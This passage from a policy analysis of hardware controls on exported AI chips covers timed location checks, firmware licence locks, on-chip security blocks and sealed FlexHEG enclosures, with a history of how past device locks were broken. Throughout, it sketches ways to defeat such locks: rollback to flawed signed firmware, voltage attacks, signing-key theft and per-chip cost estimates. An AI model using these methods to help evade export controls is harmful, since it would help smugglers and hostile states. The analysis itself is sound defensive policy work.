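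The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks, accepts that software and firmware checks are less robust than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they are still a cheap deterrent, particularly for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to falsify the location of thousands of chips. An attack on the firmware that signs the chips' replies would remove that advantage if it could be reused from chip to chip.

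Another objection is that the checks would make honest users less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing about the 2025 version of the bill, warned that foreign intruders could obtain location data from chips in government or military systems, or use the mechanism to disable them. It compared the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US encryption device that gave the government a way to read private messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw in the device in 1994, and it was never widely adopted.

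Clipper is a poor comparison for a location check that uses a timed reply. Clipper gave officials access to the content of messages, whereas a chip that signs a random number reveals its rough location but nothing about its work. The warning about disabling chips applies to a kill switch, which the June text does not require. The risk to location data is more realistic, because a spy would value a central register of every advanced AI chip's location. The June text allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep such a register, and chips inside the United States are exempt.

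The Center also expected the mechanisms to need extra components and slow the chips down. That would be true of a GPS receiver or new security hardware, but it would hardly be true of sending a brief signed message a few times a day.

### Timed checks and inspectors

In a September 2026 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found that timed location checks and physical inspections were the two best ways to verify where AI chips are. After comparing the costs and benefits of each, they found that timed checks were more cost-effective and concluded that the most effective system would probably add a small number of inspections to them.

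Timed checks and physical inspections fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. A timed check can reach every connected chip every day, but someone who has copied a key can defeat it from abroad. An inspector can see whether the hardware is present but may not be able to tell whether it is genuine. US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). In that case, an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and roughly $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The court had not ruled on these claims.

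An inspector could ask a random sample of chips to sign a new number on the spot. A replica server without a working chip could not sign it. If an owner had replaced half of a site's 2,400 chips with replicas, the chance that 20 randomly chosen chips would all be genuine would be about one in a million. If the owner had replaced only a tenth, that chance would be about 12 per cent, and the inspector would have to test 50 chips to reduce it to half a per cent.

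Inspectors would still have to choose which sites to visit. Smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau has few people to look for them. AI Frontiers argues that even a location check that is not fully secure would help the bureau decide where to look. A late reply or an unexplained failure to reply would be enough to put a site on the inspectors' list, and the owner could not avoid a visit by changing the chip's firmware.

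## Licence locks and sealed enclosures for AI chips

A failed location check can lead to an inspection of a data centre, but the chips there keep working until someone takes them away. With a licence lock, a regulator could stop the chips without a visit by withholding new licences. A locked chip does not need an internet connection, because a licence is a small signed file that the owner can deliver by any means.

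Researchers have proposed adding a licence lock to an AI chip through a firmware update, through thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, or through a second processor in a sealed enclosure. The firmware update is the only option that needs no new hardware, but it is also the easiest to attack.

### A licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of offline licensing. A regulator signs a file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and their number closely tracks how long the chip is in use.

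After secure boot, the chip would go through these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher serial number than any licence already used, grants a sensible allowance and carries the regulator's signature.
3. It records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down.
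5. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

The chip checks a licence's signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. The maker's signature on the firmware stops the owner from swapping that key for another. But anyone who stole the maker's signing key could replace the regulator's key or remove the lock.

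Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days

A chip running continuously for three years would need about 161 of these licences and would have to record which ones it had used. Ordinary flash memory is poorly suited to storing this record because the owner could copy the memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards, making the licence look unused.

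Petrie's safer option is to burn one-time bits, as the chip already does for rollback protection. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of these bits to spare. If each licence uses one bit, the number of spare bits sets how short the licences can be:

| Spare one-time bits | Length of each licence over three years | Cycles per licence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 days | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 50 | 22 days | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |
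| 161 | 6.8 days | 10¹⁵ |
| 300 | 3.7 days | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ |

With only 10 spare bits, a chip stolen just after renewal could run for more than three months. Restarts make the shortage worse. In the simplest version, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance, so each restart uses up another licence. One power cut a month would use 36 bits over three years.

A chip with no spare bits could instead create a request containing a new random number each time it starts, for the regulator to sign. An old reply would not match the new number, so the chip would not need to store anything between restarts. However, even an honest owner could not restart the chip without a signed reply from the regulator.

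### Eight threats to the licence

| Threat | Defence that Petrie offers |
|---|---|
| Altered or older firmware | Secure boot and rollback protection, with a signed report showing that the rollback counter has advanced |
| Using one licence repeatedly | A record of used licences in one-time memory, or a fresh request at each start |
| Using one licence on many chips | A permanent identity for each chip, which the licence must match |
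| Tampering with the meter | Several meters; if they disagree, the chip discards its remaining allowance |
| Running work that avoids the meter check | Tying the check to operations that the chip performs often and cannot easily skip |
| Disabling the halt | None in general; it depends on how the maker builds the halt |
| Stealing the regulator's or maker's key | Secure storage, and signatures from several regulators on each licence |
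| Stockpiling licences | Signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones |

The defences are most specific where the lock can reuse security features that chips already have. Petrie takes the H100's secure boot and rollback protection as a sign that the chip could support his design. A maker would have to add the meter check and the halt, and he can give only general advice on those because makers do not publish the details of their chips.

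Rollback protection also leaves a gap. A chip whose counter is at version 11 accepts any signed release numbered 11 or higher. Suppose version 14 contains a bug that lets the owner skip the meter, and version 15 fixes it. An owner who stayed on version 11 can wait until the bug becomes public and then install version 14. The maker cannot withdraw its signature from version 14, so the chip will accept that release until it installs a newer one.

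An owner who never updates can therefore choose the weakest release the maker has signed since the chip's counter last changed. If each release had a 10 per cent chance of containing a usable bug, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten releases contained one. A release can also be weak without containing a bug, as when Nvidia accidentally released a driver without its mining limit.

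Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest putting a minimum firmware version in each licence, so that owners would have to update to keep their chips running. This works on owners who need their chips every day and have no attack ready, but it fails once an owner can exploit a bug in the installed firmware, because the chip relies on that firmware to read the minimum version. A smuggler could also store chips until someone found a bug, though the chips would lose value in the meantime.

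### Ten thousand small locks on one chip

A physical attacker may need to defeat only one point in a firmware lock, as the voltage attacks on AMD processors and the Xbox One showed. To avoid this weakness, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock across thousands of "security blocks", small circuits on the chip that each check licences independently. Each block would also control an essential function of the chip, such as addition or data routing.

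Each block has an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random number, which the chip passes to the licence issuer through the owner. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. An old licence is useless because the number has changed. The blocks hold no secret, so imaging every transistor would not help an attacker forge a licence.

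Suppose an attacker can cut out one block without damaging the logic around it 99.9 per cent of the time. If the chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker has to remove them all, the chance of ending up with a working chip is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045, or about one in 22,000

At a success rate of 99.99 per cent per block, the chance of unlocking every block rises to 37 per cent. The success rates are invented, and the task would be easier if the chip could work with some blocks still locked. But the example shows why a technique that is good enough for one circuit may fail on thousands.

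That protection disappears if one attack opens every block. A design error copied into all of them would allow this, as would theft of the issuer's private key. An attacker might also disturb the random number generators until they repeated a number, and then reuse an old licence. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness and mixing different kinds of block on one chip, so that a single flaw opens only some of the blocks.

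One kind of licence uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, requests 50 of them at random, and accepts those 50 as a licence. An owner who had kept 100 old licences would know at most 5,000 bits, half the secret. About 25 of the next 50 would still be unknown, leaving about 34 million (2²⁵) combinations. If the block allowed one guess a second, trying them all would take about a year. Petrie expects each licence of this kind to last about a month, so guessing one could take the owner much longer than the licence would last.

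The main attacker he considers is a secret project with $1 billion to spend and at least 10,000 chips to unlock. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, which is probably more than the chip cost.

None of this has been built in silicon, and the paper reports no prototype, simulation or attack test. It bases its size estimate on circuits published by other researchers. A random number generator of about 70 transistors and a signature checker of under 9,000 logic gates together come to roughly 40,000 transistors a block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

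*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expresses doubt that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add protection against voltage glitches and against attackers who measure a circuit's power use. The doubt is reasonable, but it does not rule out the proposal, because blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip's transistors. Placing the blocks is probably harder. The designer has to make sure that no useful computation can bypass them, that they do not slow the chip, and that a faulty block does not stop an honest owner's work.

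### A second processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would leave the AI chip mostly unchanged and control what goes in and out of it. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the chip, and a sealed enclosure would protect both. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a series of reports on the idea. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), presents it mainly as a way for rival states to check that each is keeping an agreement on AI. FlexHEG could also enforce a licence on an exported chip.

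The guarantee processor reads the data and instructions passing to and from the AI chip and checks them against a set of rules. It can sign a statement about the work, for instance that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the model. It can also block work that breaks a rule. Petrie and Aarne prefer a version called the "interlock", which puts the processor in the path of the data, so the checks do not depend on what the AI chip reports about itself. They suggest building it into the network card. The card already handles traffic between servers, and data centres can replace it.

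Counting computation across many chips is harder than it sounds. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip keeps one running total, B reports 3,000, A adds its own 2,000 again, and the count reaches 5,000. The true figure is 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each interlock keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed:

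- A sends "A: 2,000" with its data.
- B adds its own work and returns "A: 2,000, B: 1,000".
- A keeps the larger figure for each chip and adds up the list, which gives 3,000.

For a million chips the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small beside the gigabytes that the chips exchange during training.

An owner could also try to get around the limit by stopping a training run just below it, saving the model and presenting the next stage as a new job. Petrie and Aarne propose a long delay before a chip accepts the saved model. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ this way would take at least 30 months.

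### Sealing a chip that gives off 1,200 watts

The enclosure would work much like the sealed case of the IBM 4758, a security module used by banks, with conducting tracks in its walls, sensors and a battery. Some of the sensors would also detect lasers.

The response depends on what the enclosure is protecting. Erasing the keys prevents an attacker from signing false reports, but it may leave a working AI chip. To enforce a licence, the enclosure has to destroy the chip's usefulness before the attacker can disconnect the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne list three ways:

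- Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip, and a maker could add them to existing designs.
- Thousands or millions of one-time links inside the chip could change its circuits permanently, but only if the maker designs them in from the start.
- A small amount of reactive material on the chip's surface could burn through it. They call this option more experimental.

A cheaper enclosure would use no battery and derive a key from the electrical properties of its own walls. Cutting a wall would change the key, and the chip could no longer decrypt the firmware it needs. But the firmware is the same on every chip, so an attacker who obtained one decrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the maker, could use it on all of them instead of attacking each chip separately.

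Bank modules largely avoided heat problems by running slowly. But a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to cross the sealed boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop and exchanging heat at the enclosure wall.

Sealed enclosures also make repairs difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced most of the unexpected interruptions to hardware faults. A technician cannot open a tamper-responding enclosure to replace a part, so the operator would have to seal in spare chips or throw away the whole unit when too many failed. Smaller enclosures waste less hardware, but each has to fit its chip closely.

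Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. An exporter would most want to know how much this would cost per device, but Petrie and Aarne say that nobody can easily estimate it.

The hardware built so far has been modest. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) described a proof of concept then being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype in 2025 that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, which can help identify the type of work it is doing. This gives a verifier useful evidence, but it is far from an interlock that can stop a chip inside an attack-resistant box. They also cite an enclosure that detects intruding objects by radio, but its developers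 had tested it only with metal probes.

### Months on paper

| Design | Estimated time | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | 3 months, then 6 months | A proof of concept, then a more robust version |
| Hardened security on the chip | 18 months to 4 years | Development by leading chip firms |
| FlexHEG added to existing designs | 2 to 4 years | Deployment, if the parts are easy to integrate |
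| FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Development, and replacement of older chips in leading AI work |

Petrie gave the firmware figures and thought deployment was possible within a year. CNAS made the estimate for hardened security in January 2024. It expected the main difficulty to be making chips that reveal or resist tampering, and described the overall timetable as "months in the most optimistic case, years in the most likely case". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds another four years before enough chips in use would have the feature.

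In their longest estimate, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for chips with it to replace those already in use. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. The same report set 2027 as the date by which FlexHEG should be ready, because companies planned to build so many data centres before 2030.

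As of April 2026, 27 months after the CNAS estimate, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed both embedded off-switches and FlexHEG as "requires R&D", its label for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Petrie had estimated six months for a firmware licence, but by then his paper was about two years old and there was still no public product.

The estimates may still be right, because they measure how long the work would take once a chip maker committed engineers to it, and makers have had little reason to do so. No customer asks for a chip that a regulator can stop, and the June text of the Chip Security Act does not order the Commerce Department to require one. Nvidia did build location software when governments and customers pressed it to account for its chips. The estimates are better read as how much notice a government would have to give than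 as forecasts of when locks will arrive. A government that wanted hardened chips in 2030 would need makers to start soon.

Outside researchers could do part of the work. Petrie and Aarne divide FlexHEG into projects that total roughly 50 to 90 person-years before integration, and estimate the cost at $10 million to $100 million. But only the chip maker can sign firmware for its chips, and a third party would need help from the maker or a data centre to install anything else.

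### The switch as a target

A lock that can disable smuggled chips can also disable chips held by lawful owners. Licences make this risk unavoidable because the seller cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip that never connects to the internet. The chip must instead stop working whenever it receives no new licence, whether the regulator refused one, lost its keys or had a power cut.

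*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* considers an attacker who destroys every key that can issue licences, which would permanently stop every chip that depended on them. An attacker could instead cut the connection between the issuer and a data centre. If chips used 6.8-day licences, held no spares and renewed on different days, a three-and-a-half-day interruption would stop about half of them.

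A state could also hide a weakness in the lock while helping to design it. Petrie and Aarne mention sabotage that introduces small, unpredictable errors into a rival's work and could go unnoticed for longer than a shutdown.

The proposed countermeasures mostly reduce one risk but increase another. Longer licences give an issuer time to recover from an attack, but also let smuggled chips run for longer. Backup copies make it harder to destroy the keys, but give thieves more places to steal them from.

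Sharing control among several parties is the most promising reply. Suppose n parties each hold a key and a licence needs k signatures. An attacker has to steal k keys to forge a licence, but only has to destroy n − k + 1 of them to stop all new ones:

| Rule | Keys needed to forge a licence | Keys an attacker must destroy to stop all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
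| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |

A government's refusal to sign has the same effect as a destroyed key. Under a 3-of-3 rule, any one government could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. The 2-of-3 rule prevents this, though two governments could still act together against the third.

Petrie and colleagues propose other limits on abuse. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Owners and governments could also agree to use FlexHEG only for verification, with no power to block anything. That agreement would remove the danger of a remote shutdown, but it would also remove the lock, so the seller would again have to rely on reports and inspectors.

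The 2024 interim report offers a compromise in which a chip could always return to a permanent set of minimal rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. This would limit how much a hostile regulator could restrict the owner. But Petrie and Aarne point out that if someone found a flaw in that permanent version, the maker could not force a fix, so every owner could return to a release with a known flaw.

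A buyer's choice may depend on which failure would be worse. A company renting out computing power might accept a small risk of a shutdown to get the best chips, but a hospital system or a foreign army probably would not, however many governments held the keys.

### Old chips and other suppliers

New hardware cannot lock chips that people already own. A firmware update could add a licence lock to some of them, but smugglers would not install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives would work mainly on buyers who intend to stay on good terms with the seller.

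Old chips without locks would soon provide only a small share of total computing power. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold each year. If every new chip had a lock from today and growth continued at that rate, unlocked chips would provide 43 per cent of the total after one year, 19 per cent after two and 8 per cent after three. This makes the gap temporary for anyone trying to keep up with the leading AI companies. The growth helps less against a buyer who needs only a fixed amount of computing power, because the old chips would still do the same work.

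Locks could also drive customers away. Foreign buyers who fear a shutdown can look for chips without locks, and China is investing heavily in making its own chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a game-theory model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's chip development. The paper also calls the main objection to remote disabling political, because many states would not accept another country having the power to switch off their computers.

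CNAS replies that the supply chain for the most advanced chips runs through a few allied countries. If those countries all agreed to require locks, a buyer could not get an equally good unlocked chip from any of them. That argument weakens as Chinese chips improve, and hardened locks may take most of a decade to become common.

The other reply is that a lock can let chipmakers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Petrie suggests that makers might accept licensing if it gave them this access, and CNAS recommends promising the access in advance to firms that build the security features. A buyer who can choose only between a locked Nvidia chip and a much weaker domestic one may take the lock. A buyer who can already get unlocked Nvidia chips would be worse off with locked ones, so the seller would have to require the lock or offer a lower price, faster approval or larger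 orders in return.

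## What decides how long a lock lasts, and which attacker to plan for

No chip maker sells an AI chip with a licence lock, so the best evidence of how long one would last is the record of other locks. The table below lists them roughly by the time from release to a full or public bypass, with the two that have no known full bypass at the end.

| Lock | Released | First bypass | Full or public bypass | Point of attack | Could the maker repair units already sold? | Reach |
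|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denuvo on *Resident Evil Requiem* | 2026 | About an hour | About an hour | Checks on the player's computer | For later releases | Mostly reusable |
| iPhone carrier lock | June 2007 | 11 days | 8 weeks | Phone circuits, then software | Yes | Per phone, then reusable |
| AACS film discs | April 2006 | 8 months | Almost 10 months | PC player programs | Only on new discs | Reusable |
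| Nvidia mining limiter, version 2 | May 2021 | About 3 months | 11 to 12 months | Workload detector; final method unpublished | Yes, but owners could keep old drivers | Reusable |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | 13 months | 13 months | Boot ROM | No | Reusable |
| DJI no-fly zones | By 2014 | 1 to 2 years | About 3 years | GPS signal, then drone software | Yes, if the owner updated | Reusable |
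| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | Just over 3 years | About 4 years | Memory connections, then signing key | Not once the key was known | Reusable |
| AMD EPYC Milan attestation | March 2021 | Under a year | About 5 years | Secure processor | No | Per chip, then reusable |
| iPhone boot ROM, 4S to X | 2011 to 2017 | 2 to 8 years, by model | The same | Boot ROM | No | Reusable |
| AMD microcode check | 2017 | More than 7 years | The same | Published example key | Yes | Reusable |
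| Xbox One | November 2013 | Nearly 11 years | Over 12 years | App software, then boot ROM | App software only | Reusable, then per chip |
| Xbox 360 | Late 2005 | About 12 months | Nearly 21 years for a lasting software-only bypass | Hypervisor | Yes, for the early flaws | Reusable |
| iPhone Secure Enclave | September 2013 | By March 2018 | None known | Limits on passcode guesses | Partly | Reusable, with each phone in hand |
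| IBM 4758 bank module | By 1999 | 2001 | None known through the sealed case | Commands in the banking software | Yes | Each bank separately |

The times range from an hour to two decades, so an average would mean little. The last column varies much less. Attackers ended up with a method they could reuse on other units in every case except the Xbox One and the IBM module.

### Why some locks outlasted others

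Locks fell quickly when capable people had a strong reason to start at once. The mining limiter cost graphics card owners money every day, and the carrier lock kept phone owners off the network they wanted. Xbox One owners could already run their own programs, so they had less reason to attack the console's lock, which lasted 12 years. But motive does not explain every case. AMD's microcode error went unnoticed for more than seven years, even though it was in some of the world's most widely used processors.

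The owner of a restricted AI chip has a much stronger motive to break its lock than most hobbyists do. The security researcher Rohlf (2024) expects anyone trying to escape an export control to spend far more than people spend on jailbreaking phones. He makes this point about the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which supporters of chip locks often cite as a success.

How long a lock lasts depends more on whether work on one unit helps with the next than on physical access, which almost all the attackers had. Soldering on a single iPhone led within weeks to an unlock that needed only software, whereas an Xbox One attacker still has to repeat the voltage attack on each console. The IBM module is the exception on access, because the banks' guards may have protected it as much as its sealed case did.

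When devices share a secret, one successful attack can compromise many of them. Sony's signing key, the HDCP master table and the AACS processing key each exposed a whole product line once attackers had it, whereas each IBM module generated its own secret. AI chips can also have separate identity keys, but the maker's signing key remains a shared secret however well the designers protect each chip.

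Makers recovered best from attacks when owners kept needing something from them. DirecTV could disable pirate cards because viewers needed its daily signal, and Apple can refuse to approve an old system version. Owners of DJI and Nvidia products needed nothing more from the maker if they were content with old software.

Legal action has a mixed record. A lawsuit seems to have helped stop one group that bypassed Denuvo, but AACS's legal demands prompted people to repost a key more than a million times. Legal threats would probably do little to deter a chip smuggler, because someone who already risks prison for moving the hardware risks little more by unlocking it.

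New chip generations could also limit the damage. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if makers fix known flaws about every two years, attackers will have to start again, and that a variety of designs would confine each break to a fraction of all chips. But this depends on makers finding the flaws. AMD repeated its microcode error in successive generations, and a single voltage attack worked on three generations of its processors.

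### What public dates leave out

The table probably makes locks in general look weaker than they are. People rarely write about a lock that protects a product until nobody wants it any more, and the best-known lists cover devices that hackers already found interesting. The table may also overstate the strength of some unbroken locks, because a lock that nobody has seriously attacked looks the same as a strong one.

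Secrecy has the opposite effect. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed national security experts for a 2024 study of how to protect AI models from theft. Many said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. They were talking about attacks in general, not chip locks, but a state that could unlock restricted chips would have the same reason to keep it secret.

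The date a break becomes public is therefore only the latest that the first break could have happened. For example, someone may have broken version 2 of Nvidia's mining limiter weeks before anyone published a full bypass.

How to correct for this depends on the attacker. The dates are a fair guide for ordinary owners, who have to wait for a public tool, though they may slightly understate how long a lock lasts. They overstate how long it would last against a state, by an unknown amount.

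### Three settings and five levels of attacker

CNAS divides the settings for controls on chips into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. In a minimally adversarial setting, the holder has little reason to attack the chip. A covert adversary wants to get around the control but has something to lose if an inspector notices, while an open adversary does not care who notices. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around a control, whether an ordinary company or a hostile state.

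RAND's scale measures what an attacker can do. Its 2024 study defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce:

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited professional experience | Several days | $1,000 |
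| OC2 | Professional hacker taking an opportunity | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top state on one of its highest priorities | 1,000, with skills years ahead of the public | Years | $1 billion |

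The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Such a state could therefore assign 100 specialists to break a chip lock for a year, the scale of an OC4 operation, even if the lock were not a national priority.

RAND designed the scale for thieves who break into a company, so it needs adjusting for people who attack chips they own. Outside attackers at the first three levels start with no access to their target, but a chip's owner already has physical access. The scale's budgets are also too low. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would cost $72 million, seven times the budget of an OC4 operation. A buyer who can afford the chips can afford a serious attempt to unlock them, and is more likely to be limited by skill and time than by money.

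States also pay less for each attack than the full cost of developing it. RAND notes that they maintain and reuse tools, so the cost of another operation can be small. An estimate that a lock "costs $1 million to break" may be right for a company starting from nothing but far too high for an intelligence agency.

The scale applies unchanged to stealing a signing key from the chip maker, because that is an ordinary break-in. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled employee who has access that outside hackers lack. In a workshop with 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some routes into an AI company, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, were feasible even for amateurs. A signing key is easier to guard than the research ideas they studied, because the maker can keep it in one sealed module. A maker that did not keep it there would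 give attackers a way around every defence on the chip.

### Which control suits which holder

Neither CNAS nor RAND assigns its categories to particular buyers of AI chips. The match below is approximate:

| Holder | Setting | RAND level | Controls that suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established reseller or cloud company that needs future supply | Minimally adversarial | OC1 to OC2 | Signed firmware, software location reports, a register of chips |
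| Data-centre operator tempted to sell chips on | Covertly adversarial | OC2 to OC3 | Timed replies signed by the chip, tamper-evident parts, random inspections |
| Smuggling network or shell company | Openly adversarial once the chips have moved | OC3, or higher with a rich customer | Checks on the buyer before sale; a licence lock that takes work to remove from each chip |
| State that has agreed to inspections | Covertly adversarial | OC4 to OC5 | Guarded sites, tamper evidence, inspectors, information from staff |
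| State or state-backed laboratory with smuggled chips | Openly adversarial | OC4 to OC5 | None has yet proved sufficient; limit the number of chips that leave |

A chip holder can change from one type of attacker to another. The smuggler in Malaysia behaved like a covert adversary while inspectors were visiting, then became an open one after shipping the chips to China. A seller who plans only for the company named on the order form will choose a control that is too weak.

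Whether tamper evidence is useful depends on whether the adversary is covert or open. O'Gara and colleagues define a tamper-evident measure as one that doesn't prevent an attack but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply, so it deters only people who expect an inspection. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough where occasional inspections are possible, and sees it as an achievable step before makers attempt full tamper-proofing. O'Gara and colleagues call a chip tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and budget to tamper with it, so the same chip could be tamper-proof against a reseller but only tamper-resistant against a state.

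*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms mostly look for errors in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government can also use voltage attacks and work out a chip's secrets from its power use, with equipment anyone can buy. States can cut and rewire circuits. For the first two tiers, the paper's goal is to make breaking the lock cost more than obeying it. For states, the lesser goal is reliable evidence of tampering, much as international nuclear inspectors try to detect cheating, not make it impossible.

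The nuclear comparison works for a state that has signed an agreement and lets inspectors in, but it doesn't help an exporter whose chips have disappeared into a country that admits no inspectors. The paper also warns that a state could secretly add a weakness to every chip in a production run during design or manufacture, and that inspectors might miss it.

Where inspectors have access, a verifier can rely less on the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that data centres could add to existing AI hardware. Guards and inspectors would make sure it was wired correctly, but would not need to examine the inside of the silicon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds sources of evidence that firmware attacks cannot defeat because they do not depend on hardware, such as whistleblowers and staff interviews.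 The value of a whistleblower programme, though, depends on how many people know of the cheating and how loyal they are.

CNAS recommends that export licences reflect these differences. The Commerce Department would allow chips into riskier places only as their security features improved, so it would not rely on a new control in the hardest setting first.

### Making every chip expensive to unlock

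Rohlf argues that a lock must be extremely costly to defeat, and that the cost should at least rise in proportion to the number of chips. His example of failure is a programming error in firmware that every chip runs. A key that each chip derives from tiny manufacturing differences does better, because an attacker may need special equipment to extract the key from each chip.

A large buyer can spread the cost of finding a reusable attack across many chips. If the attack costs $1 million to find, that is only $10 a chip for a buyer with 100,000 chips, and making it ten times as expensive to find would add only $90 a chip. A cost that recurs on every chip can't be spread this way.

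Breakage can matter more than labour. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an attack takes $2,000 of work per chip and ruins 5 per cent of chips worth $30,000 each. The average cost is

$2,000 + (0.05 × $30,000) = $3,500 per chip

The extra cost is about $3,700 per surviving chip, or an eighth of the purchase price, which a smuggler could probably afford. With these figures, the extra cost would equal the purchase price if the attack ruined about 47 per cent of the chips, and would reach $34,000 per working chip if it ruined half. A sealed enclosure that destroys the chip when someone makes a mistake could therefore deter an attacker even if experts can sometimes open it.

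*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. The obstacle may be machine time rather than money. An ion-beam machine can cost $100 an hour to rent, so the $2,000 per chip in the illustration would buy 20 hours. At that rate, unlocking 2,400 chips would take 48,000 hours, or about five and a half years on one machine running day and night. Ten machines would finish in under seven months. A state could find ten machines, but a smuggler might struggle to do so without attracting attention. Cheaper methods that take minutes per chip, such as a well-tuned voltage attack, would remove this limit.

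Rohlf also thinks that a lock must be "near perfect to provide long term value". That is right when a flaw affects every chip and the maker cannot fix it. It is too strict as a general test, because a lock can be worth having even if it only delays the attacker.

### A lock that holds for one year in four

Suppose a chip is useful for 48 months and a licence lock stops it completely for the first 12. The owner loses 25 per cent of the chip's working time but a larger share of its value, because a chip is worth most when it is new, before rivals buy faster hardware. If the value of the chip's work halves each year, its four years are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 units, and the owner loses 8 of the 15 units, or 53 per cent.

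These figures are illustrative, and the halving is an assumption that suits a company trying to keep up with the leading AI developers. An owner with a fixed job, such as running an existing model for surveillance, would lose closer to 25 per cent.

| Time the lock holds after purchase | Share of a 48-month life denied | Share of value denied if value halves yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 17% |
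| 6 months | 13% | 31% |
| 12 months | 25% | 53% |
| 24 months | 50% | 80% |

The table counts time from each chip's purchase, but time to break starts at the lock's release. If a reusable bypass appears 12 months after release, a chip bought in month 9 stays locked for three months, and a chip bought in month 13 is never locked. Suppose the maker sells the same chip at a steady rate for two years and never repairs the flaw. On average, the lock denies about 15 per cent of each chip's value, not 53 per cent.

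The maker can recover some of this loss by fixing the flaw in chips it has not yet sold, as Nvidia did with the RTX 3060 and Nintendo with the Switch. Fixing the flaw quickly in production may therefore be worth more than a somewhat stronger lock at launch, because hostile owners cannot refuse a fix made before the chip is sold. The seller can also stop shipping the affected chip until the fix is ready.

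### Finding flaws with AI

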